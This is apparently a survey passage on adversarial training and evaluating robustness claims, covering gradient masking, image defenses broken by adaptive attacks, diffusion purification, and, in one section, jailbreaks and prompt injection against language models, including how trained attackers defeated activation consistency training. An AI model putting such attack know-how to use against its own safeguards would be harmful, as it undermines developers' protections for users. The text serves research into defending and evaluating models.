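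Researchers still disagree about why a network takes the bent solution. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) induced the collapse by adding features to natural images that help with ordinary classification but are not enough for robust classification. This suggests that the data, as well as the attack, play a part. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), a collapsed network has lost almost all of the features that several classes share.

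Two papers from 2026 look for the cause of the collapse in the network's weights. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular trigger sets off. They repair collapsed networks by retraining or reinitializing some of the weights, and they limit unusually large weights during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that does not show up in the training loss. Both explanations are consistent with the small network in which a single overgrown filter caused the damage, and neither contradicts the account in which the bent surface makes the inner attack fail.

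### Changing the images or the labels

Other variants changed the images or labels that the network trains on, and four of them are near the bottom of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking of April 2026. Croce and Hein tested all four in 2020, one of them in two versions. The table shows the accuracy the designers claimed and the accuracy left after each attack. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and the DLR loss compares class scores regardless of their scale.

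| Network | Claimed | APGD on cross-entropy | APGD on DLR, any wrong class | APGD on DLR, each wrong class in turn | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 56.64% | 48.41% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 40.33% | 33.61% | 29.35% |
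| Bilateral, second version | 66.9% | 69.62% | 36.58% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
| Mądry and colleagues' challenge network | 47.04% | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |

On the five altered networks, a strong attack on the usual cross-entropy loss gives roughly the accuracy the designers claimed, so extra steps of ordinary PGD would probably not have exposed the weakness. The gradient-free Square Attack also failed to expose it, leaving the networks between 59% and 67% accurate. Accuracy fell only when the attack used a different loss, and it fell further when the attack targeted each wrong class in turn. On the challenge network, the choice of loss changed accuracy by less than two points.

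Cross-entropy can mislead an attacker in two ways, both visible in its gradient. If z are the class scores, p the probabilities that the network derives from them and y the correct class, then

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x\big(z_i-z_y\big).$$

If a network is extremely confident, the probabilities of all the wrong classes are close to 0 and the gradient vanishes. The DLR loss avoids this problem. Croce and Hein divided all the class scores of one such network by the same constant. This left its predictions unchanged but restored the gradients, and ordinary PGD then estimated its robustness much more accurately.

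An attack can also fail when the wrong classes have similar probabilities, because the gradient pushes the image towards all of them at once and the loss can rise without causing an error. This probably explains much of what happened with bilateral adversarial training, because it trains the network on labels that spread some of the probability across the wrong classes.

In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) started from the finding that the average squared length of the loss gradient was 395.0 on an undefended network and 3.8 on an adversarially trained one. They reasoned that if gradients are extremely small, gradient attacks will probably fail however many steps they take, so they set out to train networks with a low loss and small gradients. But small gradients can also be a sign of gradient masking.

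Their method takes one step from a random start towards the most likely wrong class. It then moves part of the label's probability from the correct class to the others, giving the most to the least likely classes and almost none to the most likely wrong class. In one worked case, the correct class keeps 50% and the other nine get about 5.6% each.

Without the changed labels, the method was reportedly about as robust as Mądry and colleagues'. With them, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy was 63.7%, against 47.2% for PGD training. The changed labels accounted for nearly all the claimed gain, but the two networks that Croce and Hein tested were less robust than the challenge network by 15 and 17 points. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had failed in a similar way. Masking does not explain all of the 15- and 17-point shortfalls, since the altered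 networks classify between 90% and 93% of unaltered images correctly, against 87% for the challenge network, and training for robustness usually lowers that accuracy.

Even a loss built on class scores can mislead an attack. One term raises a wrong class's score and another lowers the correct class's, and if one term's gradient is much larger, it determines nearly every step. In *AUTO-ART*, a survey combined with a testing tool, Talluri (2026) calls this problem imbalanced gradients and reports that Margin Decomposition, an attack designed for it, did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defenses. The AutoAttack figures for altered networks may therefore still be too high. Talluri also cites evidence that TRADES masks its gradients under some training settings, such as certain batch sizes and learning rates.

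An altered loss does not always lead to a large drop in robust accuracy. The published TRADES network lost only 3.4 points under AutoAttack, from 56.43% to 53.08%. A network trained with geometry-aware reweighting, which gives some training images more weight than others, has 59.64% robust accuracy on RobustBench. A network of the same architecture that also trained on extra photographs, but without the reweighting, has 59.53%. The reweighted network was tested with a very slightly smaller perturbation budget, so the reweighting seems to have added little or no robustness, but it did not destroy it.

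### How strong the inner attack has to be

The inner attack can be weaker than the attacks used for testing. Wang and Zhang trained one network with Mądry and colleagues' inner attack, seven steps of size 2, and another with two steps of size 8. Under 100 steps of PGD, the seven-step network kept 47.2% accuracy and the two-step network 46.2%. Wong and colleagues trained two small digit classifiers at a budget of 0.3, one with 40 steps of PGD and one with a single step from a random start. They then used an exact solver to compute true robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1, which was 96.7% for the PGD network and 96.8% for the one-step network.

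The solver could not handle the full budget of 0.3, and the one-step network did less well there. Its accuracy was 88.77% under PGD and 82.93% under AutoAttack, a drop of 5.8 points. The drop between the same two attacks was 1.1 points for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which has a different architecture.

On CIFAR-10, the methods that needed less computation and avoided collapse were about as robust as the original. The accuracy of Wong and colleagues' one-step network fell from a reported 46.06% to 43.21% under AutoAttack, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign network has 43.93% on RobustBench. The challenge network, which is much larger than either, has 44.04%. The accuracy of "free" adversarial training, which uses each gradient calculation to update both the weights and the attack, fell from 46.19% to 41.47%. Many networks trained with multi-step PGD had similar drops of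 three to five points.

A strong attack can still fail as the inner attack if the network's design makes the gradients unreliable. According to RobustBench's entry for the defense with discontinuous activation functions, an adaptive attack reduced an adversarially trained network with the same kind of activations to 0.16% accuracy. The min-max objective did not protect it, presumably because the inner attack could not find strong adversarial images to train on.

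Adversarial training protects a network only to the extent that the inner attack comes close to finding the worst allowed image. If the attack falls well short, training can reward the network for masking its gradients, because masking also lowers the measured loss. This supports the second explanation over one based on clear gradients alone, but the two depend on each other, because training needs usable gradients and a good inner attack keeps them usable.

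Training on adversarial examples may not be the only way to make a network robust. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe a 2019 method that penalizes curvature in the loss as an alternative to adversarial training. If the loss is low at an image and changes slowly around it, the worst-case loss nearby must be low too. Croce and Hein tested two CIFAR-10 networks trained with this method using AutoAttack. Accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 41.4% to 38.50% for one network and from 36.3% to 33.70% for the other. The better result is close to the 40% that would weaken the case for crediting adversarial training in particular, though an attack designed for curvature penalties might lower both results.

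## Other kinds of perturbation and language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from attackers who stayed within the norm and budget that the designers had used in training. Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss over only those changes, so its objective gives no guarantee against others. Researchers can measure how much protection carries over to other changes to an image, but for language models they don't agree on which changes to allow.

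### Past the training budget

Mądry and colleagues attacked their trained networks with PGD at a range of budgets. The MNIST network, trained at 0.3, kept most of its accuracy up to that budget and lost it abruptly just beyond. The thresholding filters in its first layer probably caused this, since training tends to set thresholds just above the attack budget. If the threshold is 0.32, for example, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't push any black pixel past it, but an attacker with a budget of 0.35 can push all of them past it, and most of a digit image is black. Photographs have no such common pixel value, and Mądry and colleagues note the sharp drop only for MNIST.

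Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, trained the MNIST network with PGD at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and attacked each version with the same PGD. Accuracy under attack was 95.53%, 92.65% and 91.14% at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.4, accuracy was 11.35% on both attacked and unaltered digits. Because 1,135 of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set are ones, the network had almost certainly learned to answer "one" every time.

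Sharma and Chen attribute the collapse to the size of the changes, which are visible at such budgets. Size is a sufficient explanation from 0.5 upward, where an attacker can turn any digit into a plain grey square. It can't be the whole explanation at 0.4, because Tjeng and colleagues verified that a network with certified training classified 51.02% of digits correctly under every change of up to 0.4. Some robustness was therefore possible at that budget, but PGD training did not achieve it.

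### Attacks in another norm

In their main experiment, Sharma and Chen did not apply the 0.3 limit. They used three undefended networks with the same architecture to make adversarial examples from 1,000 test digits, then tested the adversarially trained network on those examples. They compared PGD at larger limits with the elastic-net attack, which keeps a weighted sum of the change's ℓ1 norm and squared ℓ2 norm small. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so the attack tends to change a few pixels a lot. The attack's confidence setting determines how far the undefended networks must score the wrong class above the others.

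| Attack | Success rate | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| Elastic-net, confidence 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Elastic-net, confidence 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Elastic-net, confidence 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 |

The sizes are averages over the successful examples. An ℓ1 size of 34.3 equals turning about 34 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white, and thresholds suited to changes of 0.3 can't filter out changes that large. Sharma and Chen didn't use the adversarially trained network's own weights, so a white-box attacker could presumably have succeeded with smaller changes.

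They argue that the elastic-net examples look much less distorted than the PGD ones, and that ℓ∞ is therefore a poor measure of how different two pictures look. They judged this from sample images and concede that invisible changes are hard to make on simple greyscale digits. Some of their examples may not be fair tests, because Mądry and colleagues had found that ℓ2 changes of size 4 could make people misread a digit too, although they had used a different attack. The examples that fooled the network 94.5% of the time had an average ℓ2 change of 4.2. Those that fooled it 39.9% of the time averaged 2.6, and are better evidence that the network was making real mistakes.

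Robustness in one norm carries over only partly to another, even for a linear classifier. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower the classifier's score by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, whereas an ℓ1 attacker does best by putting the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight.

With weights (1, 0) the score is 0.6, and an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacker needs a budget of 0.6 to bring it to zero. With weights (1, 1) the score is 0.8, and the ℓ1 attacker needs 0.8 but the ℓ∞ attacker needs only 0.4. These weights are the best possible against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks respectively, so getting the most robustness in one norm means giving up some in the other.

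On photographs, the sets of allowed perturbations overlap much less. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* compares CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255. The ℓ1 attacker can change seven of an image's 3,072 numbers by the full 255, far more than the ℓ∞ limit of 4 per number. The ℓ∞ attacker can change all 3,072 numbers by 4, a total of 12,288, or about six times the ℓ1 budget.

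### Training and testing in several norms

A designer who wants protection in several norms can put all of them into the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{p}\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S_p}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here 𝒮ₚ is the set of changes allowed in norm p. The simplest version runs the inner attack once per norm and trains the network on the example with the highest loss, so each added norm takes more computation. On MNIST, networks trained against attacks in three norms masked their gradients for two of them, so their reported robustness was unreliable.

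Random restarts in the attacks might also lower the published accuracies. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* notes that *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* does not mention using them. The later paper tested its own networks without restarts to keep the comparison equal. On the MNIST challenge network, 50 restarts had lowered accuracy by almost three points.

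Talluri tested ten networks from RobustBench's ℓ∞ ranking for CIFAR-10 to see how much accuracy figures for a single norm leave out. On average, accuracy in the worst of several norms was 23.5 points below accuracy in ℓ∞ alone, and accuracy averaged over the norms was 12.3 points below it. The paper's abstract gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness as 23.5 points, but its own results put that gap at 11.2.

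The size of the gap is uncertain. Talluri lists budgets from 0.01 to 0.3 for ℓ∞, from 0.1 to 2.0 for ℓ2 and from 1 to 10 for ℓ1, but doesn't state which of them produced the 23.5-point drop. Any of these networks would fail almost completely at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, so the figure can't cover all the listed budgets. The paper also gives 23.5 points as the drop for the leading network alone. That network's ℓ∞ accuracy is 70.69%, so its accuracy in its worst norm would still be about 47%. Only one attack covered ℓ1, and a better one could widen the gap.

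The direction of the result is more believable than the exact number. All four networks that Talluri profiled individually were least robust to ℓ1 perturbations, as one would expect for networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Talluri also cites a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, who tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Under the worst of these, the models did worse than random guessing.

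### Why these failures leave the original claim intact

Mądry and colleagues defined robustness relative to a stated set of allowed changes. They chose the ℓ∞ set and left broader measures of visual similarity to future research. The figures that later attackers could barely lower, 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, apply to that set. An ℓ1 attack tests a property that Mądry and colleagues did not claim. They did claim that the MNIST network was robust to ℓ2 changes, and that claim failed.

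The accuracy losses outside the perturbation set fit the second explanation well. Training removes adversarial examples where the inner attack searches for them, so protection should weaken against perturbations that exceed the budget or are bounded in other norms. If adversarial training had taught networks to recognise objects as people do, much more of the accuracy should have carried over to these perturbations.

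### Why the inner attack is harder for text

Two attacks on large language models resemble adversarial examples. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model is only supposed to process, such as a web page or an email. In principle, developers could train against both as they do for images, by repeatedly searching for the prompt that works best against the current model and training the model to resist it.

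Searching for adversarial inputs is much harder in text than in images. PGD can change a pixel value slightly, following the gradient of the loss, but text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), which can't be changed by small amounts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker who adds 20 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, and the gradient only roughly indicates which ones would help. Mądry and colleagues found that repeated PGD runs on an image end at nearly the same loss, but this may not hold for searches over text.

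The set of allowed changes has no agreed boundary either. A photograph of a ship still shows a ship after an attacker changes each pixel value by up to 8, but an attacker can write anything to a chatbot. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, assume that a harmful request and its disguised version need not share any of the user's words. Rewording can also change the right answer. A question about how to prevent a crime may closely resemble one about how to commit it, but the model should answer only the first.

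The loss is also inexact. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, which researchers often leave to another model. Shah and colleagues use an automatic evaluator that rates each answer on a five-point scale, convert the rating to a number between 0 and 1, and count 0.5 or more as a successful attack. The choice of objective can matter a great deal. Talluri describes a 2025 attack in which Geisler and colleagues raised the success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50% by replacing the usual objective. Similarly, the accuracy of several altered versions of adversarial training for images collapsed only when attackers changed the loss.

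### Two substitutes for PGD

Developers can still search over text by having a second language model propose disguised versions of a harmful request and keeping those that work. They then train the target model to respond as it would have to the undisguised request. Because the search takes so much computation, developers may want to run it once and reuse the prompts, but the training examples then no longer adapt to the current weights. Image networks trained partly on examples made on other networks had a similar problem, and PGD reliably fooled them.

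The other approach is to search over numbers instead of words. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each layer computes further lists, called activations. Developers can run PGD on these numbers within a budget and train the model to behave well under the worst perturbation found. This restores a usable gradient and a precise boundary, but the boundary no longer describes what an attacker can do. A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no text an attacker could type, and a prompt with very different wording may lie far outside the budget. Protection against real prompts therefore depends on whether robustness to changes in these numbers carries over to changes in wording. Robustness carried over only partly from one norm to another.

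### Activation consistency training

Shah and colleagues compared two methods that train on prompts found by a search. Both use pairs of prompts, one plain and one that an attacker has altered. For jailbreaks, the altered prompt is a disguised request that gets the undefended model to comply. For prompt injection, it is an ordinary task with a planted instruction.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the model's output. The model learns to give the altered prompt the same response that the undefended model gave to the plain one. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the activations instead:

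1. Run a frozen copy of the undefended model on the plain prompt and store its activations at the last few tokens before the answer begins. There are about six of these tokens. They mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, so they are the same for both prompts.
2. Run the model in training on the altered prompt.
3. Adjust its weights so that its activations at those tokens match the stored ones.

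As a formula, ACT minimises

$$\mathbb E\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(p_{\text{altered}})[\ell,t]-h_{\text{init}}(p_{\text{plain}})[\ell,t]\big\|^2,$$

where h[ℓ, t] is the list of activations in layer ℓ at token t, θ stands for the current weights, and "init" marks the frozen copy. If the undefended model refuses a plain harmful request, ACT trains the new model to enter the same internal state, and so to refuse, when it reads the disguised version. Both methods also train on harmless prompts to preserve ordinary behaviour. ACT doesn't perturb the activations, so it isn't an example of the second approach, and neither ACT nor BCT runs an inner attack against the current weights.

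### Results against a trained attacker

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. For each defended model, they trained a separate attacker, a language model that learned by trial and error what worked against that model. A jailbreak target counted as broken if any of 40 attempts succeeded, and a prompt-injection example if any of eight did. The table gives the percentage of cases broken. The attacker had not seen these cases in training, except for a few of the jailbreak targets.

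| Model | Jailbreak: no defense | Jailbreak: ACT | Jailbreak: BCT | Injection: no defense | Injection: ACT | Injection: BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 1 | 1 | 100.0 | 37.0 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 0 | 30 | 96.3 | 59.3 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 14 | 36 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 80.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 | 33 | 57 | 100.0 | 96.3 | 98.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 0 | 15 | 90.9 | 49.5 | 42.6 |

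Another table in the paper gives 100% for prompt injection on both defended Gemma models.

In the injection tests, ACT failed in the same way as the earlier image defenses. It had lowered the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from the same benchmark to 0.2% on Qwen3-1.7B, 0.7% on Qwen3-8B and 2.0% on Gemma. The trained attackers raised these rates to 63.0%, 59.3% and 96.3%. They had eight tries per example, but at a 2% success rate, at least one of eight independent tries would succeed only about 15% of the time, so most of the increase came from adapting to the defense.

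The jailbreak results are much better, with attack success rates of 0% or 1% for three of the five ACT models, but the test was weaker. Each jailbreak attacker trained on about 1,800 attempts, compared with about 19,200 for each injection attacker. An attacker that learns from its successes also gets almost no signal from a model that refuses everything, much as PGD gets none from a masked gradient. A rate of zero may therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attacker had no successes to learn from.

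One injection result suggests that the trained attackers could miss attacks. On GPT-OSS-20B with ACT, the fixed attacks succeeded 39.3% of the time on average with one try each, while the trained attacker reached only 37.0% with eight tries. Reusing the best fixed attack would probably have worked better than the trained attacker. Shah and colleagues also say that they did not test white-box attacks that use the model's gradients. Such attacks are realistic because anyone can download the weights of these five models.

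The defenses also made the models less capable, as adversarial training does with image classifiers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the jailbreak version of ACT lowered scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, and BCT lowered them by 0.4 to 2.4. BCT beat ACT in only one injection result, on Phi-4-reasoning, and that model's accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 69.6% to 6.7%.

Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with SecAlign, an earlier defense that teaches a model to prefer responses to the user's instruction over responses to a planted one. Even the fixed attacks succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 63.6% without a defense. They warn that this is not a fair test of SecAlign, because its designers did not intend it for reasoning models.

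In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks had overcome several training-based defenses for language models.

### Which explanation fits

The injection results fit the explanation that adversarial training withstands adaptive attacks because it trains on the worst case for the current weights. ACT and BCT used a fixed set of training prompts. Several models trained this way became almost immune to similar prompts, but an attacker who adapted to the new weights still succeeded.

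These defenses also differ from PGD training in several ways, any of which could explain the failures. Their attackers could add any text they liked, whereas attackers of PGD-trained networks must stay within a fixed perturbation budget. Shah and colleagues adjusted finished models with a few hundred examples, while Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images from the start. Even a perfect inner attack might not have prevented the failures.

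The comparison between ACT and BCT is cleaner because both used the same pairs of prompts. ACT did better in eight of the ten tests against trained attackers, although the difference on Gemma's injection test was tiny. Neither method had an inner attack, so the worst-case explanation can't account for ACT's better results.

Shah and colleagues think that BCT makes refusal depend on a learned chain of reasoning, while ACT determines whether a model will refuse before the reasoning begins. In support, they replaced each defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that favoured complying. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the BCT models complied. But ACT may also do better partly because it gives a trained attacker less to learn from, and only stronger attacks could rule that out.

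A more direct test of the worst-case explanation would be to train two copies of the same language model on the same number of prompts. One copy would train on a fixed set, and the other on prompts found by a new search against its current weights at every stage. If researchers then attacked both copies with equal effort, any difference in robustness would come from the inner attack.

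## What the pattern implies for judging a new defense

A paper that proposes a new defense usually reports one robust accuracy figure in its abstract. Later attackers have lowered some of these figures by a fraction of a point and others to zero. The design of the defense gives a fair idea of how far its figure is likely to fall.

### Does the defense lower the worst-case loss?

A designer can raise accuracy under attack by reducing the loss on the worst allowed image or by making that image harder to find. A better search undoes the second kind of gain, so there should be a reason to expect a new design to reduce the worst-case loss. In adversarial training, the inner attack provides that reason, but some designs have none.

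In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine defenses that do extra work on each image as they classify it. One of them, the anti-adversary defense, changes the image so that the classifier becomes more confident in the answer it already gives. Apart from rare rounding effects, this can't turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the defended classifier makes the same mistakes as the undefended one. Its designers nevertheless reported 79.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. The extreme confidence flattens the loss, which stops PGD and hampers attacks that use the class scores, such as Square Attack. Croce and colleagues used RayS, which needs only the predicted label, and measured 66.6% robust accuracy both with and without the defense.

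k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), the defense with discontinuous activations that fell furthest on RobustBench, makes the search harder on purpose. Each layer keeps its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which units survive, and the class scores then jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by estimating the gradient from 20,000 small changes to the image, and ran 100 steps of PGD with the result. This was the attack that took the adversarially trained version down to 0.16%, from 50.0%.

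A designer who combines a new defense with adversarial training therefore has to show that the attack used in training works through the new defense. ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers attacked it with BPDA but did not average over the random choice of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues added the averaging and reduced the accuracy of the version without adversarial training to 15%. The version with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone, presumably because the attack used in training had also missed strong adversarial examples.

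### What does the base network score alone?

Many designers add their defense to a network that someone else has already adversarially trained. To judge the addition, a reader needs the network's robust accuracy both with and without it, measured under equally strong attacks. The RobustBench ranking of April 2026 allows this comparison for three networks with added parts, but it doesn't include a base network for k-WTA.

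| Added part | Base network alone | Combination, AutoAttack | Combination, best-known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural-ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-WTA | none listed | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse is added to a network after training. It replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which removes their gradient. The stronger attack restores the gradient with BPDA. MeanSparse seems to add 1.6 points to the top-ranked network under AutoAttack, but the combination is 0.6 points below the original network under the stronger attack.

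The neural-ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation, which its designers chose so that small disturbances should die away. They reported a gain of 4.7 points. Croce and colleagues attacked the base network alone and ran the resulting images through the full model, which reduced its accuracy to 65.02%. Counting an image as misclassified if either this attack or AutoAttack succeeded on it lowered the figure to 64.20%. The attack that ignored the block did better than one aimed at it, which is a warning sign of masked gradients.

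The designers had also tried transferring images, on a smaller network trained with TRADES, but they used AutoAttack's output. By default, AutoAttack returns the original photograph when it fails to fool the network, so with a robust base most of the transferred images were unaltered. On 1,000 test images, the combination scored 60.9% on AutoAttack's output. When Croce and colleagues instead transferred the images with the highest loss, whether or not they had fooled the base, the combination scored 52.2%, below the 53.9% for the base alone.

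The 0.6-point gap for MeanSparse is only 61 images out of 10,000. Both scores are upper bounds, and attackers have tried harder to lower the one for MeanSparse, since RobustBench lists only an AutoAttack result for the base. Extra attacks on plain adversarially trained networks have usually lowered their scores by 0.13 points or less, so the base would probably stay ahead. MeanSparse therefore has no demonstrated benefit, though nobody has shown that it makes the network weaker. The other two gaps, 2.1 and 2.4 points, are wide enough to suggest that the added part does some harm.

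The choice of column also matters to anyone who reuses the ranking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models give up, names MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model because of its 75.28% score. By best-known accuracy, MeanSparse ranks second, behind the model it was built on.

### When the standard test does not apply

AutoAttack is a reasonable first test for a new defense that meets RobustBench's three conditions (usable gradients, deterministic output and no optimization loop). The RobustBench paper also describes an automatic warning that appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below what the gradient attacks had left. When the paper was published in 2021, k-WTA was the only entry that had triggered the warning.

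A defense can pass AutoAttack and still not be robust. AutoAttack had already been run on four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and it only partly broke two that their own attacks broke completely. They argue that no automated tool can ever be enough, because for any fixed attack someone can build a defense that stops it but is not robust.

A defense that breaks one of the three conditions needs a different test. The recommendations of Croce and colleagues come to roughly this:

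1. Attack the base network and pass the highest-loss images through the full defense, including those that did not fool the base.
2. Run attacks that need no gradients, such as Square Attack and RayS, on the base and on the full defense. If the defense does no better than the base, it has added nothing.
3. Run APGD, with several losses and restarts, through the whole defense.
4. If the gradients vanish or don't exist, use BPDA and try several approximations. For one defense that cleans the image in repeated steps, the attack that worked averaged the gradients from all the half-cleaned images.
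5. If the defense is random, average over many draws or fix the random seed.
6. Write an attack for this defense in particular. If it does worse than an off-the-shelf attack, the attack is at fault.

### Nine defenses that adapt to each image

The nine test-time defenses show how much these steps can change a result. The table compares each defense's claimed accuracy with the accuracy Croce and colleagues measured and with the accuracy of the base network alone. The last column gives each defense's time to classify an image, as a multiple of the base network's.

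| What the defense does to each image | Claimed | Re-tested | Base alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes its features through a neural ODE | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Raises the loss for all classes at once | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the current answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Changes it until a detector finds it normal | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
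| Restores structure typical of natural images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Changes it until two altered copies agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Takes one step towards "unattacked" | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Corrects the network's activations (budget 2) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Adds noise and removes it with a second network | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

In the first five rows the base was already robust, and none of the five defenses improved on it. Some of the shortfalls are small, since one point is 10 images out of 1,000. Croce and colleagues also had to process images for the fifth defense in batches of 50 instead of 512, which may have weakened it. For the activation-correcting defense, they measured 34.5% when they repeated the designers' own test, while the designers had reported 50%.

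The last four defenses were built on a base with little or no robustness, and three of them kept 13% accuracy or less. The exception, adaptive denoising purification (ADP) in the last row, lost more than half of its claimed accuracy but still kept 33.7% with an ordinary classifier that scores zero by itself. Its designers had attacked it with BPDA, treating the cleaning step as if it did nothing, although the step is differentiable and an attacker can compute its gradient.

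### Purification with diffusion models

ADP belongs to a family of defenses that has become the main rival to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Like PixelDefend, these defenses clean the image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. DiffPure, the best known, adds random noise to the image, which partly masks the attacker's changes, and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Its 2022 paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy.

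An attacker has to differentiate through dozens of denoising steps, and storing them all takes more memory than a graphics processor usually has. DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and doesn't need to store the steps, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the long denoising process with a short one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and differentiated through that. With PGD averaged over 20 random draws per step, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% under the adjoint method and 46.84% under the new one. Three other defenses fell as well:

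| Defense | Under BPDA | Under Lee and Kim's attack |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP, another diffusion purifier | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO, which uses no diffusion | 47.18% | 0.00% |

The ADP result agrees with the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues had found independently. Lee and Kim also differentiated directly through the neural-ODE block on the TRADES network, and its accuracy fell to 49.28%, more than four points below the base.

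AutoAttack did badly on these defenses even with the better gradient. It left DiffPure at 63.60% accuracy and ADP at 59.53%, 17 and 26 points higher than the averaged PGD did. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes such failures to gradients that vanish or explode over many steps, the memory needed and the randomness. BPDA fails for another reason. Its usual approximation assumes that the defense returns an image nearly unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this holds for blurring or JPEG compression, but that a diffusion model changes even an unaltered photograph considerably.

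Researchers have since found a way to compute the exact gradient. *ADBM* (2024) applied gradient checkpointing to DiffPure and described a reliable test as computationally demanding but worthwhile. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) use the same idea in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Their attack stores only the partly cleaned images and the noise from each step. It then works backward, reloading one image at a time, repeating that step and computing its gradient. This takes more computation, but memory use no longer grows with the number of steps.

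Du and colleagues also found that randomness can distort a score in either direction. DiffPure may clean the same image differently each time, so they tested each attacked image with a single cleaning and with the average of 50. If an attacked image fools the classifier in 60% of cleanings, a single test still counts it as correctly classified 40% of the time, while the average almost always gets it wrong. If it fools the classifier in only 30% of cleanings, a single test counts it as a success for the attacker 30% of the time, though the average would usually be right. Under their own attack, accuracy fell from 45.69% with one cleaning to 42.75% with 50. On DiffAttack's images, it rose from 55.49% to 61.57%. The DiffAttack paper had reported 46.88%, which overstated the attack's strength.

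The estimates for DiffPure have been fairly steady since 2023. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a re-test that gave 45.83%, close to Lee and Kim's figure and to Du and colleagues' single-cleaning result. Lee and Kim used 512 images. With a sample that size, chance alone can shift a score by about two points, so the three estimates are practically the same.

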